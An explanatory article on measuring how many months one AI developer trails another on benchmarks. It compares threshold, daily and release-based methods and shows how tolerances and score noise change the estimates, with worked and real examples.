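# Measuring the lag between AI developers by time-to-match

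## What a lag in months is and where the measure came from

Time-to-match measures how far one AI developer trails another, as the number of months between the date the leader first reached a given score on a test and the date the follower first equalled it. If one company's model first scored 60% on a mathematics test in March and a rival's model first did so in September, the rival trailed by six months. Research groups, government institutes and independent analysts all publish such figures. They mostly compare models that anyone can download with models available only through the developer's own service, or Chinese developers with American ones. In 2026 their estimates for a single model ranged from about two months to eight, so it matters how each estimate was made.

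### Benchmarks, leaders and frontiers

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models, with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, MATH Level 5 has hard competition problems, and Cybench has hacking exercises. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right, and it means little apart from its test. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, scored 51% on GPQA Diamond and 8% on Cybench, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation that tracks AI progress. These scores do not show that the model was six times better at science than at hacking, because Cybench may just be the harder test.

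The leader and the follower can be two laboratories (such as OpenAI and Anthropic), all the developers of two countries, or two classes of model, most often open-weight and closed models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's servers. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the phrase overstates how much developers share, since most keep back the training data or part of the code. For questions of control, the weights matter most. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but Meta had little means of enforcing that once people had the files.

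Many strong open-weight models are Chinese, so comparisons between China and the United States overlap heavily with comparisons between open and closed models. The overlap is not complete, however. Epoch AI's data for comparing the two countries include Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model available only as a service, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model.

Each side's frontier is the best score that any of its released models has reached by a given date. A new release raises the frontier only if it beats every earlier model on the same side, and few do. In Yaroslav Bulatov's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a running chart of the lag, 23 of the 324 open models set a new high among open models.

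### Points on one date, months between equal scores

A hypothetical chart has the months of one year along the bottom and scores from 0 to 100 up the side. The leader releases models that score 40 in January, 60 in May and 70 in September. The follower reaches 40 in July and 60 in November. The two frontiers look like staircases, with the follower's below and to the right of the leader's.

The score gap is the vertical distance between the two curves. At the end of November it is 10 points, because the leader is at 70 and the follower is at 60. The lag is the horizontal distance. At a score of 60 it is six months, because the leader reached that score in May and the follower reached it in November.

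The score gap and the lag can change independently. At the end of July the score gap was 20 points (60 against 40), and the lag at a score of 40 was six months, from January to July. By November the lag was still six months, but the score gap had halved because the leader was improving in smaller steps. A chart of score gaps alone would have made it look as if the follower was catching up, though it had not become any quicker.

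Published comparisons report both score gaps and time lags. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's closed model o1 beat Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5. *Archi* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for the CMS experiment, a particle detector at CERN, reports both measures for one test. Human judges scored the best version built on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, 0.36 points below the one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and level with the one built on GPT-5.3, a model about four months old. The team considered the time lag relevant to its choice between open and closed models, given the cost and privacy advantages of an open model.

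### Why people want months

Points on different tests are different units. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month before Llama 3.1 405B appeared. By Epoch AI's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Llama by 2 points on MATH Level 5, by 3 on GPQA Diamond, and by 10 on both Cybench and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. The average of those four numbers would have no clear meaning, because a point near the top of an easy test may represent a quite different amount of progress from a point near the bottom of a hard one.

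A lag in months needs no explanation, whereas a gap in points is hard to interpret without a comparison, even on a scale built to combine many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at around 7 points on its own combined index, and added that this was similar to the difference between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. When it reported a gap of 8 points in May 2026, it compared it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

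Measuring the lag in months also puts different tests in a common unit. Suppose the five invented models above were also scored on a second, harder test, where the leader's three scored 5, 15 and 35 and the follower's two scored 5 and 15. In November the score gap would be 20 points on the harder test and 10 on the easier one, but the lag would be six months on both.

Months are also useful because people plan in them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and anyone with the weights can train away its safeguards. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, the lag is a rough guide to how long governments and companies have before an open model shows it too. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers described the lag as a window for assessing frontier capabilities, according to *Time*. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) draws a parallel with computer security, where researchers wait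 to disclose a flaw until the company responsible has had time to patch it.

The direction of change also matters for policy. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told Time that if the gap kept widening, regulators could worry less about open models, because anything alarming would appear first in closed ones, which are easier to regulate. If the gap narrowed, regulators would face the harder question of whether and how to regulate open releases, where no central party is responsible for the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives the closed models' lead as a length of time, less than one year, in a chapter on the challenges that open weights pose for policymakers. All of this reasoning assumes that equal scores mean roughly equal abilities, which critics of the measure dispute.

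### From GPT-3 to Epoch AI's 2024 report

In 2022, before anyone published regular estimates of the lag, Ben Cottier counted the months other developers took to match GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from May 2020. His count appears in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Cottier wanted to know how quickly a capability spreads from its first developer to others, partly because that speed affects who leads and by what margin. The answer depended on the follower. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first equally good model with shared weights, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months, and researchers had to apply for access to it.

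OPT-175B was also the first successful deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3. Cottier counted a replication as successful only if its performance was within 2% of the original's on the same benchmarks. The study suggests that limited access to computing power delayed followers most, followed by a lack of expertise, but that falling costs helped them replicate the models. Cottier estimated the computing cost of the final training run at $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, and the drop came from better chips, published findings and free software.

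*Frontier AI Regulation* put similar intervals into a table in 2023, under the heading "Time to Proliferate". It lists about two years from DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 to an openly released equivalent, OpenFold, about three months from ChatGPT to a cheap imitation called Alpaca, and about one week from Meta's announcement of its first LLaMA model to the appearance of the weights on public websites. Only the reproduction of AlphaFold 2 resembles a match in the sense used here. Alpaca was an attempt to recreate ChatGPT rather than a proven equal, and the LLaMA weights were leaked, so the week measures how fast a single model spread. The table also includes Gopher, which DeepMind had in December 2020 but announced a year later. An outsider counting from GPT-3's announcement to Gopher's would have got 19 months instead of seven.

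Epoch AI turned such case studies into a systematic comparison in a November 2024 report led by Cottier. According to Time, the researchers collected hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and compared the best open and closed ones on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They also compared the computing power used in training, which is only a rough proxy for capability because more efficient methods sometimes let an open model match a closed one with less. Overall, they found that the best open models performed like closed models from about a year earlier.

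In one of the report's cases, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which matched that first version, on 23 July 2024, a lag of a little over 16 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found a similar lag on its own test, WeirdML, where the Meta model matched GPT-4's performance more than a year later.

But the one-year average hid a lot of variation. Özcan and colleagues note in their summary of the report that the lag ranged from about 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Measuring the lag in months makes results from different tests comparable, but the results can still differ widely. The choice of benchmarks could therefore determine whether open models seemed close behind or nearly two years behind.

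### Who publishes estimates now

Epoch AI has remained the most regular publisher. Its running list of work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, has general comparisons of open and closed models from February 2025, October 2025 and May 2026, and one from October 2026 that covers only cyber capabilities. The list also includes an August 2025 comparison of the whole frontier with models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Separately, Epoch AI publishes the lag between China and the United States.

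Two government bodies also produce estimates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open-weight with closed models, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares individual Chinese models with American ones. In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a history of the gap between open and closed models, using different benchmarks for each era. Bulatov's chart also compares open and closed models, but takes its scores from the combined index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. The WeirdML team uses its own test.

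### The simplest case: o1-preview and R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. It was the first closed model to pass certain fixed scores on several benchmarks. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works in a similar way and was the first open model to pass the same scores. The releases were 130 days apart, which is a lag of 4.3 months, taking an average month as about 30.4 days.

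The case is simple because each side has one model with one public release date, and the two are compared at the same scores on the same tests. It gives the lag of open models behind closed ones at those scores. It also gives the lag of DeepSeek behind OpenAI, and of China behind the United States, provided that no other model on either side reached those scores sooner. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 did not fully catch up with o1-preview on another test, WeirdML, so the open models' lag behind o1-preview on that benchmark was already longer than 4.3 months and still growing.

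## How time-to-match is defined and calculated

DeepSeek's R1 was an easy case because only one model on each side mattered. Over a year or two, both sides release many models, so an analyst has to decide which releases to compare and how to combine the results. In the invented example below, three methods in current use give average lags of six, four and a half, and two months for the same six releases.

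### The definition

Let L(t) be the best score that any of the leader's models has reached by date t, and F(t) the same for the follower. The score gap on date t is L(t) − F(t). Let T_L(s) be the first date on which the leader reached a score of s or higher, and T_F(s) the first date on which the follower did. The lag at score s is then:

lag(s) = T_F(s) − T_L(s)

A positive lag means that the leader got there first. The lag has no value until both sides have reached s.

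L and F, the two sides' frontiers, are running bests, so they never fall. This makes sense because a side does not lose an ability when one of its developers releases a weaker model. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Fifteen days later another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5, which scored 146.6. People could still download Kimi K2.5, so the open frontier stayed at 148.2. If the calculation had used the newest model, open models would have seemed to get worse that February. A running best also never drops below a score and reaches it again, so each side has a single first date for every score it reaches.

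The six invented releases are these:

| Date | Side | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Leader | A1 | 42 |
| 1 March | Leader | A2 | 57 |
| 1 May | Follower | B1 | 44 |
| 1 July | Follower | B2 | 41 |
| 1 September | Leader | A3 | 71 |
| 1 November | Follower | B3 | 59 |

B2 scored less than B1, so it never becomes the follower's best model and drops out of the calculation. The other five give a different lag at different scores:

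| Score | Leader reached it | Follower reached it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 42 | January (A1) | May (B1) | 4 months |
| 43 to 44 | March (A2) | May (B1) | 2 months |
| 45 to 57 | March (A2) | November (B3) | 8 months |
| 58 to 59 | September (A3) | November (B3) | 2 months |
| 60 to 71 | September (A3) | Not yet | Unfinished |

At a score of 50, the lag is eight months, because A2 went well past that level in March and the follower didn't reach it until B3 in November. At 58, the lag is only two months, because A2 fell just short of that score and the leader first reached it with A3 in September. The lag therefore depends on the score, and any single figure for it is some kind of average over scores or dates.

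The difference can be large for real models too. Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 after more than 16 months, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists the same Llama model as only 71 days behind. Raschka looked for the first closed model to equal Llama's score on the Progress Index, a scale that Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. Counting back 71 days from Llama's release gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. All earlier closed models, including the first GPT-4, scored lower than Llama on this index. The two figures come from different tests, which may explain part of the difference, but they also count from different dates. The 16 months start at the release of GPT-4, while the 71 days start at the release of the first closed model to equal Llama's score.

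### The threshold procedure

One way to get an average lag is to fix a series of scores in advance and measure how long the follower takes to reach each one after the leader does. Ihle (2026) used this method to compare open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on for most of them. Each data point is the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model first crossing the same one. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* drew the same kind of timeline in 2025 for a single benchmark, WeirdML.

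A strong release often crosses many thresholds at once. In the invented example, A1 and B1 each crossed all eight thresholds from 5 to 40 on the day of release. Counting every threshold would enter the same pair of models eight times, so the procedure keeps only one data point for each pair of models on each benchmark.

For the invented releases, that leaves two data points:

- The clocks for thresholds 5 to 40 ran from A1 in January to B1 in May, which is four months.
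- The clocks for 45, 50 and 55 ran from A2 in March to B3 in November, which is eight months.

The average time-to-match is six months. A3 was the first model to reach 60, 65 and 70, in September, and no other developer had matched those levels by the end of the year.

This average depends on how far apart the thresholds are. The two-month lags at 43 to 44 and at 58 to 59 were not counted because no multiple of five falls in either range. With a threshold at every whole point, both would have counted, and the average of the four pairs would have been four months. The 17-benchmark comparison did use closer thresholds on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, because several models had similar scores. For a measure published by the evaluation organisation METR, the thresholds were task lengths in minutes rather than percentages, because METR estimates the length of task that a model completes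 about half the time.

Other trackers choose their thresholds by hand. *The Metric*, an anonymous web page, uses seven scores from 49% to 94% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. For each score, it counts the days between the first closed model and the first open model to cross it. With so few thresholds, moving one by a few points could change which models count as the first to cross it.

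In practice, no benchmark covers every model, so someone has to judge whether the first model recorded as reaching a score really was the first. The invented example leaves out this difficulty.

### The daily procedure

Epoch AI averages over dates instead. For each day in a chosen period, its researchers take the follower's best model so far and find the last date on which the leader's best model was no better. The lag for that day is the time since then, and they average the lags over the period. In symbols, the lag on day t is t minus the last date u on which L(u) ≤ F(t). The researchers also allow a small tolerance when deciding whether one model is better than another, but the invented scores are far enough apart that it makes no difference.

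On 1 May the follower released B1, with a score of 44. The leader had scored no higher than 44 until 1 March, when A2 replaced A1, so the lag on 1 May was two months. The follower then released nothing better for six months, so the lag grew by one day every day. It reached eight months at the end of October and averaged five months over that period.

On 1 November, B3 raised the follower's best score to 59. The leader had been at 57 until 1 September, so the lag fell back to two months. It then grew to four months by the end of December, with an average of three. Over the whole eight months from May to December, the average lag was:

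(6 × 5 + 2 × 3) / 8 = 4.5 months

The threshold procedure gave six months for the same releases. It counts each lag at its full length, and only after the follower has closed it, so the wait from March to November counts as eight months. Over the same wait, the daily procedure records a lag that rises from two months to eight, and the low early values pull the average down. The threshold average measures how old the leader's achievements are when the follower matches them, while the daily average measures how long ago, on a typical day, the leader was at the follower's level.

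The daily lag of a real follower rises and falls in the same way. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones on the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025, but the daily lag ranged from four to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

The choice of period matters because the lag varies so much from day to day. In the invented example, May to October gives a lag of five months, and November to December gives three. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged by three months on average over almost three years, from January 2023 to October 2025. In May 2026 it reported an average of four months, which according to its notes covers the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. This rise is weak evidence of a trend because the periods are so unequal, and a period of five months may contain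 only two or three releases that change the open frontier.

A smaller problem is that the first model on each side holds that side's record only because Epoch AI's ECI scores begin in January 2023. When comparing China and the United States, Epoch AI therefore dropped each country's first model, Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B and Meta's LLaMA-65B, because these were probably not the best models either country had at the time.

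### Counting back from each new release

A simpler method measures the lag only on days when the follower sets a new record. Yaroslav Bulatov's chart, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as D − T, where D is the release date of the new open model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score.

For the invented follower, this gives two months for B1 (March to May) and two months for B3 (September to November), an average of two. The result is so much lower because a release is when the follower has just caught up as far as it can, and the average therefore leaves out the eight-month wait.

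Raschka published two figures for one model that show how quickly such a number goes out of date. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. A reader who saw only one of the figures would have concluded that open models were two or three months behind, depending on which one it was.

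The threshold procedure can also give a much higher figure for a new model than counting back from its release. In the 17-benchmark comparison, Kimi K2.5 produced a data point of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2 because it was the first open model to cross a threshold that a closed model had crossed about ten months earlier. But it was less than ten months behind the closed frontier, because it also scored above that threshold, at a level closed models had reached more recently.

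### Looking backward and looking forward

Every finished lag has a start date and an end date. For o1-preview and R1, these are September 2024 and January 2025, 4.3 months apart. It is unclear from the dates alone whether open models were 4.3 months behind in September or in January.

Both answers are reasonable. The forward-looking lag, which corresponds to September, is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. On date t it equals T_F(L(t)) − t. The backward-looking lag, which corresponds to January, is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level.

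A government that wants to know how long it has before an open model shows a dangerous new ability needs the forward-looking lag, but that lag depends on a release that has not happened yet. At the end of December in the invented example, the leader is at 71 and the follower is at 59. Four months have passed since September, so the forward-looking lag will be more than four months, but nobody can yet say how much more. The backward-looking lag depends only on past releases, so it can be calculated immediately.

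Published figures for "the current lag" are therefore backward-looking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag does not always stay the same, so neither result means that an open model will match today's best closed model in six or seven months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in internal evaluations of other open-weight models.

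The forward-looking lag can be calculated only after the leading model has been matched. In June 2026, Bulatov's chart showed the best open model, GLM-5.2, as 3.4 months behind. According to the chart's notes, that figure refers to the score of 51, at which GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4. The closed frontier had already moved to 60 with Claude Fable 5, and it was not yet known how long open models would take to reach that level. Raschka's dates give an upper limit. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten it on the Progress Index by 4 November, so the forward-looking lag from Fable 5 was at most 148 days, or nearly five months. Bulatov used a different index, so this limit is only roughly comparable with the 3.4 months.

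Anyone who wants a forward-looking figure today has to forecast it. *The Metric* projects dates on which open models will reach the scores of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through past backward-looking lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and extended it to zero, which gave the date in the title. On that date, Raschka's count for the best open model was 93 days on the Progress Index. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously. Repeating the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with an almost flat trend.

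### Scores the follower has not reached

The follower has not yet matched A3's score of 71, so this lag is unfinished. The easiest method, averaging only the finished lags, makes a forward-looking average too low for recent dates, because short lags finish before long ones.

Suppose a leader raises its record every month on two tests, and a follower always matches each new record after three months on a coding test and nine months on a reasoning test. The true average lag is six months. Of the scores the leader reached between three and eight months ago, the follower has matched all those on the coding test and none on the reasoning test, so the average of the finished lags is three months. For scores the leader reached nine or more months ago, the follower has matched those on both tests, and the average is six months. On a chart that plots each lag at the date of the leader's release, the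 follower would seem to have become twice as fast in recent months, although its speed had not changed.

Treating unmatched releases as if they had been matched today does not solve the problem. In the table of six releases, this would add a lag of four months for A3, but four months is only the shortest its lag could be.

Dating each lag by the follower's release instead removes the error. In the example, one three-month lag and one nine-month lag end each month, so the average is six months in every month, including the latest. The latest month's data are complete because the follower's releases, and the earlier leader releases they match, have already happened. The 17-benchmark comparison dates its lags this way so that recent lags are comparable with earlier ones.

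This works as long as the follower keeps a steady pace. If the follower slows down, a backward-looking average of finished lags can mislead for a while. Suppose the follower begins to need 15 months on the reasoning test instead of nine. For six months it will not close any lags on that test, so the average will include only three-month lags from the coding test. The average will fall from six months to three while the follower is dropping further behind. It will rise to nine months only when the first of the 15-month lags closes.

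The daily procedure avoids that mistake. During those six months, the lag on the reasoning test would grow by one day every day, whether or not the follower ever caught up. Unfinished cases therefore still affect the result, but gradually.

Some cases remain unfinished for a long time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported in 2025 that open models had still not caught up with o1-preview on WeirdML 11 months after its release. R1 had fallen short of o1-preview. DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, and three other Chinese models had roughly caught up with DeepSeek, but none had reached o1. A list of finished lags would have omitted this case, even though it was the main reason to think that the lag on WeirdML was not shrinking. It is therefore useful to publish the time elapsed in unfinished cases alongside the average.

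### When the lead changes hands

The lag is negative if the follower reaches a score first, because T_F(s) then comes before T_L(s). Suppose the invented follower releases a model that scores 75 on 1 February of the next year, and the leader does not reach 75 until 1 April. The lag at 70 is then five months, from September to February, and the lag at 75 is minus two months.

A calculation that fixes one developer as leader and the other as follower can miss a change of lead. In the threshold procedure, the clock starts when the leader crosses a threshold, so an analyst needs an extra rule for any threshold the follower crosses first. In the daily procedure, whenever the follower is level or ahead, the last date on which the leader was no better is today, so the lag is zero, the lowest value it can take. An average over a period in which the lead changed hands would count the follower's time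 behind in full but its time ahead as a tie, making the follower look further behind than it was.

Some charts plot the lag as a signed number. *how far do open weights trail the frontier* plots how many months each of OpenAI's record-setting models was ahead of Anthropic at the same ECI score, with negative values where Anthropic reached the score first.

OpenAI and Google overtook each other on the ECI several times in the winter of 2025–26. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI took 23 days to match Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Google then took 70 days to match GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) and 14 days to match GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), and OpenAI took 14 days to match Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6). Counting Google's leads as negative lags, its average lag is about 12 days, which wrongly suggests that OpenAI held a steady, narrow lead. The differences in score are also small compared with the uncertainty of the index, so even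 the order of some of these models is in doubt.

Two developers can also be tied, with neither leading. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top ECI score in October 2026. The lag between the two companies at that score is the number of days between their releases, but neither is behind the other today. Comparisons between countries have mostly avoided these difficulties. Every model at the ECI frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, so Epoch AI could treat the United States as the leader throughout that period.

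## When two scores count as equal

Real scores are often only a point or two apart, so an analyst needs a rule for when the follower has matched the leader, and the choice of rule can change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open models in early 2026 would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's ECI score to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

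The tolerance is the amount by which a follower's score may fall short of the leader's and still count as equal. Cottier, for example, used a 2% margin for replications of GPT-3. Some tolerance is reasonable because scores are estimates, and a model that scores a tenth of a point less than another may be just as good. The objection is that a tolerance can only favour the follower. With a tolerance of d points, the lag on day t runs from the last date u on which L(u) ≤ F(t) + d, so a larger d can shorten the lag but never lengthen it.

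### The bootstrap test

Epoch AI's four-month figure does not use a fixed number of points. A model's ECI score depends partly on which benchmark results happen to be in the data, and the researchers estimated how much with a standard statistical method, the bootstrap:

1. They draw results at random from the full set of benchmark scores, putting each one back after drawing it. The new set contains some results several times and others not at all.
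2. They fit the index again to the new set, which gives every model a slightly different score.
3. They repeat this many times. Epoch AI used 500 such sets in a later analysis of the same index.
4. They take the best open model on a given day and an earlier closed record-holder, and count the sets in which the open model scores higher.
5. If the open model wins in at least 5% of the sets, it counts as having caught up with that closed model. The lag runs from the last date on which the open model could pass this test against the best closed model.

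With 500 sets, the open model needs 25 wins to count as matching the closed model, even if the closed model scores higher in the other 475. A match therefore means only that the data don't rule out the open model being at least as good, which is a much weaker condition than showing that the two are equal.

In step 4, the researchers compare the two models within each set, which makes the comparison paired. Pairing matters because much of the uncertainty is common to all strong models. Suppose that in three sets a closed model scores 150, 153 and 156, and an open model scores 148, 151 and 154. The closed model is two points ahead in every set, even though the two ranges overlap, so an overlap does not show that the models are level. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the interval for Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and the one for Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 150.8 to 161.4.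 These intervals also overlap, so they alone would not settle whether Kimi K2.6 had caught up.

A drawback of the 5% rule is that models with few or inconsistent results pass it more easily. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a closed Chinese model from September 2025, has a score of 143.8 in Epoch AI's data from September 2026. Its 90% interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8, so it scores 157.8 or more in about one set in 20. GPT-5, the best American model when Qwen3-Max came out, has a score of exactly 150 and no interval, because it is one of two models that anchor the scale. Under the 5% rule, Qwen3-Max would have been level with the American frontier on the day of its release, but going by the central scores, it was nearly six months behind.

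Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out six weeks later and scored higher, at 146.1. But its interval ends at 147.5, well below GPT-5's score, so the 5% rule would have put it at least three months behind. The rule would have given the better model a longer lag because that model's score was more certain.

### A fixed number of points

For its comparison of China and the United States, Epoch AI used a simpler rule that counts two models as equal if their scores are within one ECI point. The margin is the same for poorly measured models, and anyone can check the result against the published scores. Epoch AI used this rule to calculate China's average lag of seven months.

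Even with a fixed tolerance, new data can reverse close cases. When Epoch AI made the comparison, no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, more than two points below o3's 146.8. By May 2026, Epoch AI had refitted the index with more results, which raised DeepSeek-V3.2 to 146.5 and o3 to 147.3. The difference was now 0.8 points, so by the same one-point rule DeepSeek-V3.2 had matched o3 in December. China's lag on 1 December 2025 was seven and a half months on the earlier scores and under six on the later ones.

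The two rules also make Epoch AI's headline figures hard to compare. Applying fixed tolerances to the scores in the May 2026 table gives these average lags for open models from 1 January to 28 May:

| Tolerance | Average lag |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 months |
| 1 point | about 6.5 months |
| 2 points | 4.3 months |
| 3 points | 3.8 months |

Over this period, the 5% rule gave a lag of four months, about the same as a tolerance of two or three points would have given. Under the one-point rule that Epoch AI used in its China comparison, open models would have been six or seven months behind. The figures of seven months for China and four months for open models come from different periods and different rules, so they don't show that open models do better than Chinese ones. The best open models in 2026 were Chinese.

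### Kimi K2.6 under five rules

A single release shows why the lag moves so much. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and its score in the May 2026 table is 151.6. The best closed model had a score of 150.0 from 7 August 2025 (GPT-5), 150.2 from 7 October (GPT-5 Pro), 153.5 from 18 November (Gemini 3 Pro), 154.2 from 11 December (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 155.9 from 5 February 2026 (GPT-5.3 Codex). The lag on the day of release depends on which of these Kimi K2.6 counts as having matched:

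| Rule for Kimi K2.6 | First closed model it had not matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Must be at least 2 points ahead | GPT-5 | 8.4 months |
| Must be at least level | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| May be 1 point behind | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| May be 2 points behind | GPT-5.2 Pro | 4.3 months |
| May be 3 points behind | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.4 months |

As the tolerance rises, the lag falls in jumps. Raising the tolerance from zero to 1.8 points has no effect, because Gemini 3 Pro is 1.85 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. At 1.85 points the lag falls by 23 days, the time between the releases of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. At 2.6 points it falls by another 56 days, the time between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex. The size of each jump depends on the leader's release dates, not on how good Kimi K2.6 is.

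Small revisions to the scores have the same effect. By September 2026, Epoch AI had revised Kimi K2.6 to 151.0, Gemini 3 Pro to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro to 155.1. With a tolerance of two points, Kimi K2.6 fell 0.06 points short of matching Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag went back up from 4.3 months to 5.0. With a tolerance of three points, the lag rose from 2.4 months to 4.3.

Even without a tolerance, a small score revision can change the measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 in the May data, just under GPT-5's 150.00, so under the strict rule it had not matched GPT-5 and was eight months behind. In the September data, its score was 0.91 points higher, at 150.85. This put it above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro and reduced the strict lag on its release date to 4.6 months.

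### Converting points into months

Although the lag for any one model jumps, there is a simple rule for the typical effect of an error. Suppose the leader's best score rises steadily by r points a month, and the follower is G points behind. The leader was then at the follower's level G/r months ago, so:

lag = G / r

If the follower's score is wrong by e points, the lag is wrong by e/r months. A tolerance of d points shortens the lag by d/r months.

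Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of models that set a new ECI record between September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, so one ECI point corresponds to about 0.9 months, or 26 days.

Converting Epoch AI's average score gap into months gives a check on the May 2026 estimates. The gap over the same five months was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months, with an interval of roughly six to nine and a half months. Measuring the score gap doesn't require deciding when two scores count as equal, so its equivalent in months should be close to the lag under a strict rule.

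It is fairly close to Epoch AI's strict figure of six months and agrees with the 7.0 months from the published scores. Epoch AI's method notes do not explain why its strict figure is a month lower. The headline figure of four months is lower still because of the tolerance. If the 5% rule works like a tolerance of two or three points, it reduces the 8-point gap to five or six points, which converts to between 4.3 and 5.1 months. The remaining difference is expected because the formula assumes a straight line, while the real frontier moves in steps.

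The same error in a score changes the measured lag by more months when progress is slow. Epoch AI found that models without step-by-step reasoning, which led until late 2024, improved by only 6 points a year, so one point equals two months of progress. The one-point rule in the China comparison therefore allowed a gap of about twice as many months in the early part of the period as in 2025.

When the frontier barely moves, a fraction of a point can change the measured lag by most of a year. GPT-4 was the best closed model for about 11 months after March 2023. In the May 2026 data, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B from June 2024 scores 125.7, a quarter of a point below the first GPT-4. By the strict rule, it was almost 15 months behind when it was released. With a tolerance of one point, it counts as matching GPT-4, and the first closed model it doesn't match is Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024, so the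 lag is under four months.

One way to avoid the jumps is to measure against the fitted line instead of the actual releases. The line reached Kimi K2.6's revised score of 151.0 at the end of August 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was 7.6 months behind the trend. One more point would have shortened this lag by 26 days, regardless of when the closed models were released. But this measures something slightly different, because the line gives the date when a closed model would be expected to reach that score at the general pace of progress. The first closed model that actually reached it, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025.

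### Where the noise comes from

On a single benchmark, much of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of questions. Suppose a model can answer 60% of all the questions of a certain kind, and a test contains 200 of them. The standard error of its score is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the model would score between about 53% and 67% on 95% of such tests. If two models have independent errors of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.9 points. On a benchmark where the leader gains 20 points a year, 4.9 points corresponds to almost three months of lag. In practice the errors are not fully independent, because both models take the same test and a set of questions that happens to be easy raises both scores. This is the reason for making paired comparisons.

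A model's answers also vary between runs of the same test because its output is partly random. Averaging several runs reduces this part of the noise, with sixteen runs cutting it to a quarter. Averaging doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions, since every run uses the same ones.

The ECI combines many tests, so luck on any one of them affects it less. But some of its intervals are still several points wide. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is equivalent to more than five months of progress at the recent rate.

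### The first model to cross

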